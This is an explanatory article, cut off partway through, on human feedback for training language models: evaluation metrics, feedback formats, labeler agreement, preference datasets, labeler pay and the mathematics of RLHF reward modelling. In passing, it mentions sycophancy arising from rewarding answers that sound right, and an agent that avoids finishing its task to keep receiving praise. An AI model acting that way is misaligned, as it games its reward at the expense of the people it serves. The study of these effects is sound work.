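# Human feedback methods for text generation and for aligning language models with human preferences

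## What is human feedback on generated text, and why is it needed?

Human feedback on generated text consists of people's judgements of what a language model has written, which developers use to change how the model writes. A judgement can be a score, a choice between two answers, a correction or a written criticism. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI relied on such judgements to train ChatGPT, as Anthropic did for early versions of Claude. Feedback is needed because a model first learns by imitating an enormous quantity of existing text, which makes it fluent but provides little information about which of two fluent answers a person would want.

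### How a language model learns to write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be a single token, or it may be two, "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks a token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, to a prompt x as a product:

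π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.9, it gives the whole answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, written π. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, where it means the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the action is the text it produces.

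The first stage, pre-training, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make real text as probable as possible. At each position, the penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss over the whole collection of training text, which for Meta's Llama 3 held more than 15 trillion tokens. The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of that average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

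A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave a large version of Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a model of the same size with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

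Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good example responses, mostly written by human experts or a stronger model, and train the model to imitate them. The loss is the same as before, and only the text differs. Developers then usually save a fixed copy of the model, called the reference model, and use it to keep the policy from drifting too far during later training on preferences.

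### Why imitation does not rank errors

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. Suppose an example summary reads "The strike begins on Monday" and the model gives "begins" a probability of 0.6. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "starts", which would be harmless, or to "ended", which would make the summary false. Over many texts the model does learn that "ended" seldom fits such a story, but it learns this from how often the word appears, not from how serious the mistake would be.

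*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why likelihood training can fail to produce good writing. First, the objective makes "no distinction between important errors", such as invented facts, and trivial ones, such as the choice between synonyms. Second, the model has to put probability on every human example, including the poor ones. Third, the model trains on text written by people but continues its own text during generation, so an early error can lead to text unlike anything it was trained on.

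They also tested whether probability could at least serve as a measure of quality. Labelers, the people paid to judge responses, compared summaries from a model already trained on feedback. The researchers then checked how often labelers preferred the summary to which an imitation-trained model gave the higher probability. This happened half the time or less, no better than chance. Larger imitation-trained models did not reliably do better.

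A comparison between responses can teach a model what to avoid, which an example to copy does not show. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a student who wants to know how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration data contain a polite reply that apologises and promises a new date. The preference data contain the same reply and a worse one, which begins "Just say you were busy". Lambert points out that the model learns from such a pair about the response as a whole instead of one token at a time.

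### Why counting shared words is not enough

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for automatic alternatives. The classic approach compares a model's output with one or more reference texts written by people. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scores machine translations by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, for lengths one to four, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A word is counted at most as many times as it appears in any single reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 rather than 7/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat". A brevity penalty lowers the score of candidates that are too short. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) evaluates summaries, and its ROUGE-N score instead measures the share of the *reference's*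 n-grams that the candidate contains.

Both counts give wrong results for a good paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares two candidates with the reference "people like foreign cars", and only one of them keeps its meaning.

| Candidate | Share of candidate matched (BLEU's count) | Share of reference matched (ROUGE's count) |
|---|---|---|
| "people like visiting places abroad" | 2 of 5 words, 1 of 4 word pairs | 2 of 4 words, 1 of 3 word pairs |
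| "consumers prefer imported cars" | 1 of 4 words, 0 of 3 word pairs | 1 of 4 words, 0 of 3 word pairs |

The sentence about travel scores higher on every count. Papineni and colleagues knew of this weakness and wrote that BLEU need only match human judgement when averaged over a whole test collection, and that scores for single sentences would often differ from it. That standard is reasonable for ranking translation systems, but training a model on a score requires the score to be right, or nearly so, about individual responses.

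An automatic metric also has to stay accurate as the model improves. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the feedback-trained model. *The illusion of a perfect metric*, a 2025 review, gives reason to expect this drop. It cites earlier work in which the variants of ROUGE disagreed with one another more when the summaries were good.

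More recently, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to score pairs of chatbot answers against five references written by language models. The higher-scoring answer was the one users had preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A large reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score responses, got 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures). Models trained with BLEU as their reward came close to models trained with a smaller reward model. But the result depends heavily on the references. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different. The best references came from assistants such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers had already tuned them on feedback. BLEU's agreement with users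 therefore seems to come from human preferences that others had already collected. This makes BLEU useful and inexpensive, but someone still needs to collect those preferences.

Newer metrics go beyond exact matches. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, so "foreign" and "imported" can count as close. How well any metric does depends on the task. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) puts correlations with human judgement at about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries and above 0.9 for trained metrics on translation between well-resourced languages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of the main annual contest for translation metrics. Judges built on large language models were best at telling which translation system was better overall, but BERTScore and two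 other older metrics did better on individual passages. One of those metrics only counts shared runs of characters. The organisers called this result surprising and could not fully explain it. They also found that current metrics still give credit to fluent text that has little to do with the source.

Human ratings were the standard in all these comparisons. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use a metric to reduce the number of human judgements needed, not to replace them, which looks like the right practical conclusion. People judge a small sample, the metric scores a much larger one, and the small sample is used to estimate and remove the metric's bias. When two systems are compared, the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%.

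### A definition of feedback

Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of the field, define feedback as a function. It takes a prompt x and one or more responses y₁ to yₙ, and returns a judgement f:

h(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = f

For one response, the feedback f might be "good" or "bad", or a number. For two or more, it might be a ranking. It can also be text. In one of the survey's examples, a system translates a Portuguese sentence saying that the best food in the world is Portuguese as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A person could give this translation a score of 0.7. They could also mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. Marking the errors this way records the difference in seriousness that likelihood training misses.

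Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is a simplification. Two people may judge the same response in opposite ways, and a single function cannot represent both judgments. The definition also leaves out interactive methods such as active learning, where the model helps select the examples that people label.

The survey sorts methods by four questions:

- What format does the feedback take?
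- What objective does it serve?
- Do developers use it in training, or when the model generates text?
- Do they use it directly, or through a second model that predicts what people would say?

The summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues illustrates the questions. The format was a choice between two summaries, and the objective was summary quality. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices and used it to train the language model. If they had left the language model unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best of several finished summaries, only the answer to the third question, how the feedback is used, would have changed.

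Developers often say that a general assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model does the task well and follows instructions. A harmless model avoids toxic or dangerous output and follows certain norms. An honest model does not assert what is false or mislead the user about what it knows. These aims can conflict, and Fernandes and colleagues cite work that found a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They mostly set honesty aside because none of the studies they covered tackled it directly. Honesty is probably harder to judge because a labeler can quickly see that an answer is rude or off topic, but may need to do research to find out that it is untrue.

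### Preference, instruction, intention and value

Even with an objective, it matters whose wish the feedback expresses and what kind of wish it is. Four targets are easy to confuse, and the email to the professor shows how they differ. The *labeler prefers* the polite reply to the curt one. The *user asks for* advice on answering an email. The *user intends*, presumably, to hand the work in late without losing the professor's goodwill, though the prompt doesn't say so. *People value* principles such as honesty, which apply whether or not the user has them in mind. Zeng and colleagues present the polite reply as clearly in line with human values of politeness and professionalism. Yet it has the student write "I encountered unexpected challenges", which is untrue if the student simply forgot. A labeler can't know whether that happened and may well choose the polite reply anyway.

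Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, preferences, informed preferences, interests or well-being, and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) remarks that AI researchers often confuse them. The difference between instructions and intentions matters because hardly anyone wants instructions followed completely literally, though Gabriel notes that even clearly expressed intentions can be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, where "adaptive" means that people come to want what their circumstances have taught them to expect. Values avoid some of these problems but raise a political one. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people would have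 to agree on the principles to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest.

In this literature, "preferences" usually means the user's own, as shown by what the user does. But the preferences in a training set are often those of a labeler who doesn't know the user, reads the prompt and two responses, and picks one. The resulting preference pair records only that choice. How much it reveals about the user's intention, or about anyone's values, depends on what the labeler could guess and what the developers instructed the labeler to look for.

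## In what forms do people give feedback, and how reliable is it?

Labelers can record much more than a choice between two responses, though doing so has drawbacks. The table shows how they might use each common format to give feedback on the faulty translation from the previous section, "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The original sentence praises Portuguese food.

| Format | What a labeler might record | What developers can do with it |
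|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Reject | Imitate only the approved responses |
| Star rating | 2 out of 5 | Use the average as a reward, or pair high-rated responses with low-rated ones |
| Comparison | Worse than "Portuguese food is the best in the world" | Train a reward model, or train the policy on the pair directly |
| Ranking | Third of four translations | Split the ranking into six preference pairs |
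| Scores on several aspects | Accuracy 1, fluency 4 | Weight each aspect separately |
| Marked error spans | "worst": major accuracy error; "are": minor fluency error | Penalise particular words |
| Post-edit | "The best food in the world is Portuguese." | Imitate the correction, or pair it with the original |
| Written comment | "'Melhor' means 'best', so this reverses the meaning." | Have a model revise the response |

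Approving or rejecting a response takes one click, which suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. The choice carries at most one bit of information, so a rejection here would not show whether the labeler objected to the reversed meaning or the grammar. Star ratings allow degrees of approval, but each labeler has to decide what a 2 means. *Bridging the Gap* warns that reducing a complex judgement to one number can be ill-defined, and that such scores may not separate responses of similar quality.

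Labelers usually compare two responses on a scale. On the 5-point version that Lambert describes, they can call A much better, A better, a tie, B better or B much better. An 8-point scale has no midpoint, so the labeler has to prefer one response. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used an 8-point scale in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but discarded comparisons at the weakest level of preference and gave all the others equal weight. Labelers can also rank n responses, which yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A labeler who ranks four responses produces six pairs after reading four texts, while six separate comparisons would require reading twelve.

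Scoring several aspects of a text separately lets labelers record that it is readable but wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Their instructions capped the accuracy score at 5 for any summary containing a claim, however small, that was missing from the original post. Each added aspect requires labelers to make another judgement and learn another set of rules.

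The remaining formats need more skill or time. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the standard scheme for evaluating translations, professional translators mark each error with its type and severity. A post-edit requires someone who could have done the task. For *HelpSteer3*, a public collection of feedback, NVIDIA asked for comments of 50 to 250 words on each response. Labelers who compared two responses wrote only 10 to 50 words of justification, so commenting on both took about ten times as much writing. A later section covers how models learn from comments and marked errors.

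### Why comparisons became the default

Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Labelers who compare answers also don't need to share a rating scale. One person may give an answer a 4 and another a 3, even if both prefer it to the alternative. Seeing two responses also helps reduce anchoring, since people who read a text in isolation may fail to think of better alternatives and rate it too highly. The usual reward models require only data on which response was preferred, so developers often convert ratings and rankings into pairs.

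The case against ratings is weaker than their unpopularity suggests. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected absolute ratings but showed labelers two responses at a time, because earlier research had found that people agree most when they rate several outputs side by side. Seeing an alternative may matter more than whether the labeler gives a rating or picks the better response.

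A dataset that records only choices does lose detail, though, and can hide disagreement about the reasons behind them. In one HelpSteer3 example, a user wants a program that reverses the words of a sentence, reverses the letters of each word, and inserts each word's first letter between its other letters. Three labelers all preferred the first of two programs, one slightly, one clearly and one strongly. Yet three written comments on that program disagree about what was wrong with it. One correctly says that it inserts the wrong letter. Another calls the code "fully correct". The third wrongly says that the program neither reverses the words nor enforces the user's 20-word limit.

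A comparison is also only relative. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer may be wrong if the other one was worse.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two labelers give the same verdict. Some of that happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Suppose labelers A and B each judge the same 100 responses:

| | B approves | B rejects |
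|---|---|---|
| A approves | 40 | 10 |
| A rejects | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 responses, so observed agreement pₒ is 0.70. A approves 50% of the responses and B approves 60%. If they judged independently, both would approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and both would reject 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. Chance agreement pₑ is therefore 0.50, and

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

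A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose two labelers judge 100 responses. Both approve 90, and each rejects 5 that the other approves, so they never agree that a response is bad. Raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same effect with AI judges, which had high raw agreement but low kappa on one lopsided category.

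When people compare two responses shown in random order, each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is roughly 2 × (raw agreement) − 1. For example, raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of about 0.46.

Other agreement statistics also correct for chance. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of labelers, even when some judgements are missing, and Gwet's AC1 is less affected when some verdicts are rare.

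### How often labelers agree

Stiennon and colleagues found that when comparing summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers, who set the standard, agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labelers may not have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Agreement among researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and rose to about 95% when they had discussed the cases. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from oversights or unclear criteria, although people may also give way to one another in discussion.

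Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority judgement of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Removing low-confidence judgements made the reward model worse, which suggests that noisy labels are still useful.

Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" meant, whereas Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers to judge more as the researchers did. The tasks also differed, and there are more grounds for preferring one reply over another in an open-ended conversation than for preferring one short summary over another.

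People can agree more often when asked narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some qualities are hard to judge even on their own. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. Unanimous verdicts also become rarer with more judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five labelers agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

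People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so nobody had to guess what the user wanted. Ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 repeated comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten points off. Suppose each person has a settled preference and misreports it with probability e, independently each time. Two judgements then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e is 0.2, so one judgement in five would contradict the person's own preference.

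*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering, which looks remarkably high next to these figures. Three to five labelers scored each pair from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. This probably makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes cases where people differ for good reason. A later section covers disagreements that reflect different values.

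### Errors that labelers share

People can agree closely in their feedback and still all make the same mistake. *Bridging the Gap* cites research on positivity bias, in which people who trained learning agents gave far more praise than criticism. An agent may then avoid finishing its task, since finishing ends the praise. Lambert also describes a prefix bias, in which the opening of a response disproportionately influences the choice.

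Hosking and colleagues tested for this kind of spillover by sometimes showing labelers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it is no more likely than others to contain false statements or contradict itself. Labelers correctly marked these responses down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. They had apparently decided that the response was bad overall and then rated its specific faults to fit that judgment.

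The same team asked whether an overall score reflects factual accuracy. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, and another group checked them for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators agreed more on errors that took less effort to check, with an AC1 of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

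They then varied the style by giving models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, possibly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. The correlation does not show which causes which, and the researchers were not neutral judges of the errors because they were testing their own hypothesis. But the mismatch over cautious answers is hard to explain unless tone affected the crowdworkers' judgement.

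Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues encouraged labelers to check claims by searching the internet, and barred them from using language models. Rewarding a model for sounding right also contributes to sycophancy, which a later section covers.

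### How developers buy judgements

Most large developers buy preference data through vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the labelers. Lambert describes a small contract as about $500,000 over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and difficult cases, and the vendor then delivers a batch of data each week. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration and discards a larger share of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

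The schedule is tight because the most useful data are on-policy, which means labelers judge responses from the current model or a closely related one. A team whose training software isn't ready pays for judgements of a model it has already replaced. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably go unused. He also says vendors have delivered only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

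Stiennon and colleagues calibrated their labelers both before and during data collection. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. New labelers then went through paid training, where they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not continue. After training, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so the team could track agreement. Most batches also repeated one standard type of comparison, which would have revealed a gradual shift in the labelers' criteria. Few buyers of large datasets can supervise labelers this closely.

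### The main public datasets

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. Researchers therefore rely on a few public datasets. HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") comes from work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit discussions.

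| | HH-RLHF | SHP | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 162,000 comparisons | 385,563 pairs | 40,476 pairs |
| Who wrote the responses | Anthropic's models | Reddit users | 17 models |
| Who judged them | Individual crowdworkers | Reddit voters, collectively | 3–5 labelers per pair |
| Format | Choice between two replies in a live chat | Two comments, with their votes and times | Score from −3 to 3, with short reasons |

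In about 118,000 of HH-RLHF's comparisons, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful reply, so a developer has to reverse those choices. Wang and colleagues criticise the dataset for its weak models, simple prompts and limited quality control. They were promoting a replacement, but the low agreement and the dead links support their criticism.

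SHP is larger because nobody had to hire labelers. It treats a Reddit comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score, since earlier comments have more time to collect votes. This rule doesn't correct for the effect of displaying scores publicly, which is that comments with high scores attract more votes. The Stanford team also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. SHP's successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds material from Stack Exchange and has more than a million examples.

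HelpSteer3-Preference is the smallest dataset and took the most work per pair. More than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions took part, with relevant degrees required for science questions and software experience for code. Even so, the choice of vendor may have affected the scores. Scale AI's labelers mostly gave firm judgements, while Translated's, who handled the multilingual questions, gave far more scores near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect either a difference in labeler training or easier prompts. A difference in labeler training would be a concern for anyone who uses preference strength to train a model.

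### Pay and working conditions

The work can involve disturbing text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME that outsourced workers in Kenya had helped make ChatGPT less toxic for less than $2 an hour. Research on content moderators has found harms ranging from slight discomfort to lasting psychological damage, though *Bridging the Gap* notes that moderators probably see worse material, more often, than most labelers. Some labelers also read private material. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported, based on leaked documents, that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

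Low pay has persisted. Dawn published an investigation by the news agency AFP, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Koebler (2026) reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers were still underpaid for AI training and moderation. Some of these workers have organised through the Data Labelers Association.

A better-paid market has grown alongside this one. AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour in early December 2026, across 3,262 rates on 49 platforms. Its *AI Training Rate Card* showed offers from $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents. These are advertised rates, not earnings, and the board covers platforms that recruit publicly, so the figures are a poor guide to the pay of outsourced workers in Kenya. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes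 the better-paid workers as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

An hourly rate also leaves out unpaid hours. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, US data workers describe unpaid training, waiting for tasks, time pressure, unclear evaluation criteria and no mental health protections. Time pressure probably affects the data too, because checking a fact takes longer than judging tone.

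## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs to build an automatic scorer, then trains a language model to earn high scores from it. The standard recipe has three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers train the model to imitate good example responses and save a copy as the reference model.
2. **Reward modelling.** They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses labelers would prefer.
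3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model, now the policy, responds to new prompts. The reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that made this recipe standard, used about 10,000 examples in the first stage, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. No labelers take part in the third stage. The reward model judges the responses instead, because the policy may write millions of them during training, far more than people could read.

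### From simulated robots to text

The method began with tasks other than text generation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip. They showed people two video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the rewards that the network predicted. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Across the paper's Atari games and robot tasks, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

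*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. Text made the problem simpler in some ways. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, but a response to a fixed prompt ends the episode, so the whole response can count as one action with one reward. The policy also starts with the ability to write competently, whereas agents in ordinary reinforcement learning usually start by acting at random.

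Ziegler and colleagues first collected comparisons while the policy was training and used them to retrain the reward model 19 times. This kept the reward model up to date, but a bug in any part stopped the whole system, and they often noticed poor labels only after a run had finished. They recommended collecting comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which Stiennon and colleagues then did.

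### How choices become scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a different last layer. The new layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x, instead of probabilities for the next token. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of the text. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

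Labelers never supply this number, so training has to infer it from their choices. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. If response w has reward r_w and response l has reward r_l, the probability that a labeler prefers w is

P(w preferred to l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With equal rewards the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

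The formula also follows from a simple account of how people choose. Zeng and colleagues assume that a labeler perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks the response whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of this loss over all preference pairs:

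loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is now the response the labeler chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey of RLHF, take an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The second case also pushes the two scores apart nearly three times as hard, so training concentrates on pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

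The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the model can learn only those differences. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 101 and 100, and developers could add a different constant for every prompt without changing the fit. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Developers set the zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

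The Bradley-Terry model implies that if labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also implies that labelers almost never make mistakes when one response is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. They assumed that labelers choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

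### The objective and its best policy

If the third stage simply maximised reward, the policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. A later section covers this problem, called overoptimization. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. For one prompt, it is

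KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

summed over all possible responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The weight β sets the price of moving away. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to define part of the task. Their labelers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic.

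This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write J for the quantity to maximise:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Call its total Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

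π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives

J = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

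| | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

With β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing by their total, 2.79, gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β makes C dominate, but moves the distribution almost three times as far from the reference model. Even at β = 1, C gains so much that B becomes slightly less likely, although B's reward is above the reference model's average of 0.70.

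Adding 5 to all three rewards would change nothing, because the factor exp(5/β) appears in every weight and in Z, so it cancels. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore doesn't matter here. Its scale does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that works for one reward model may therefore be too small or too large for another.

Under the formula, the result also depends strongly on the reference model. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward about 13.8 higher to become as likely as one whose reference probability is close to 1.

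Developers can't calculate π* directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of even 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used. In a test with a known reward, the team estimated the best achievable result by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). The trained policy was still well short of that estimate after 2 million training continuations, but further training closed most of the gap. A later section describes DPO, which rearranges the formula for π* to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

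### REINFORCE and the use of a baseline

Reinforcement learning approaches the best policy by trial and error. The policy writes a response, receives a reward, and changes its parameters so that the response becomes more or less likely. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does this directly. First, fold the penalty into the reward:

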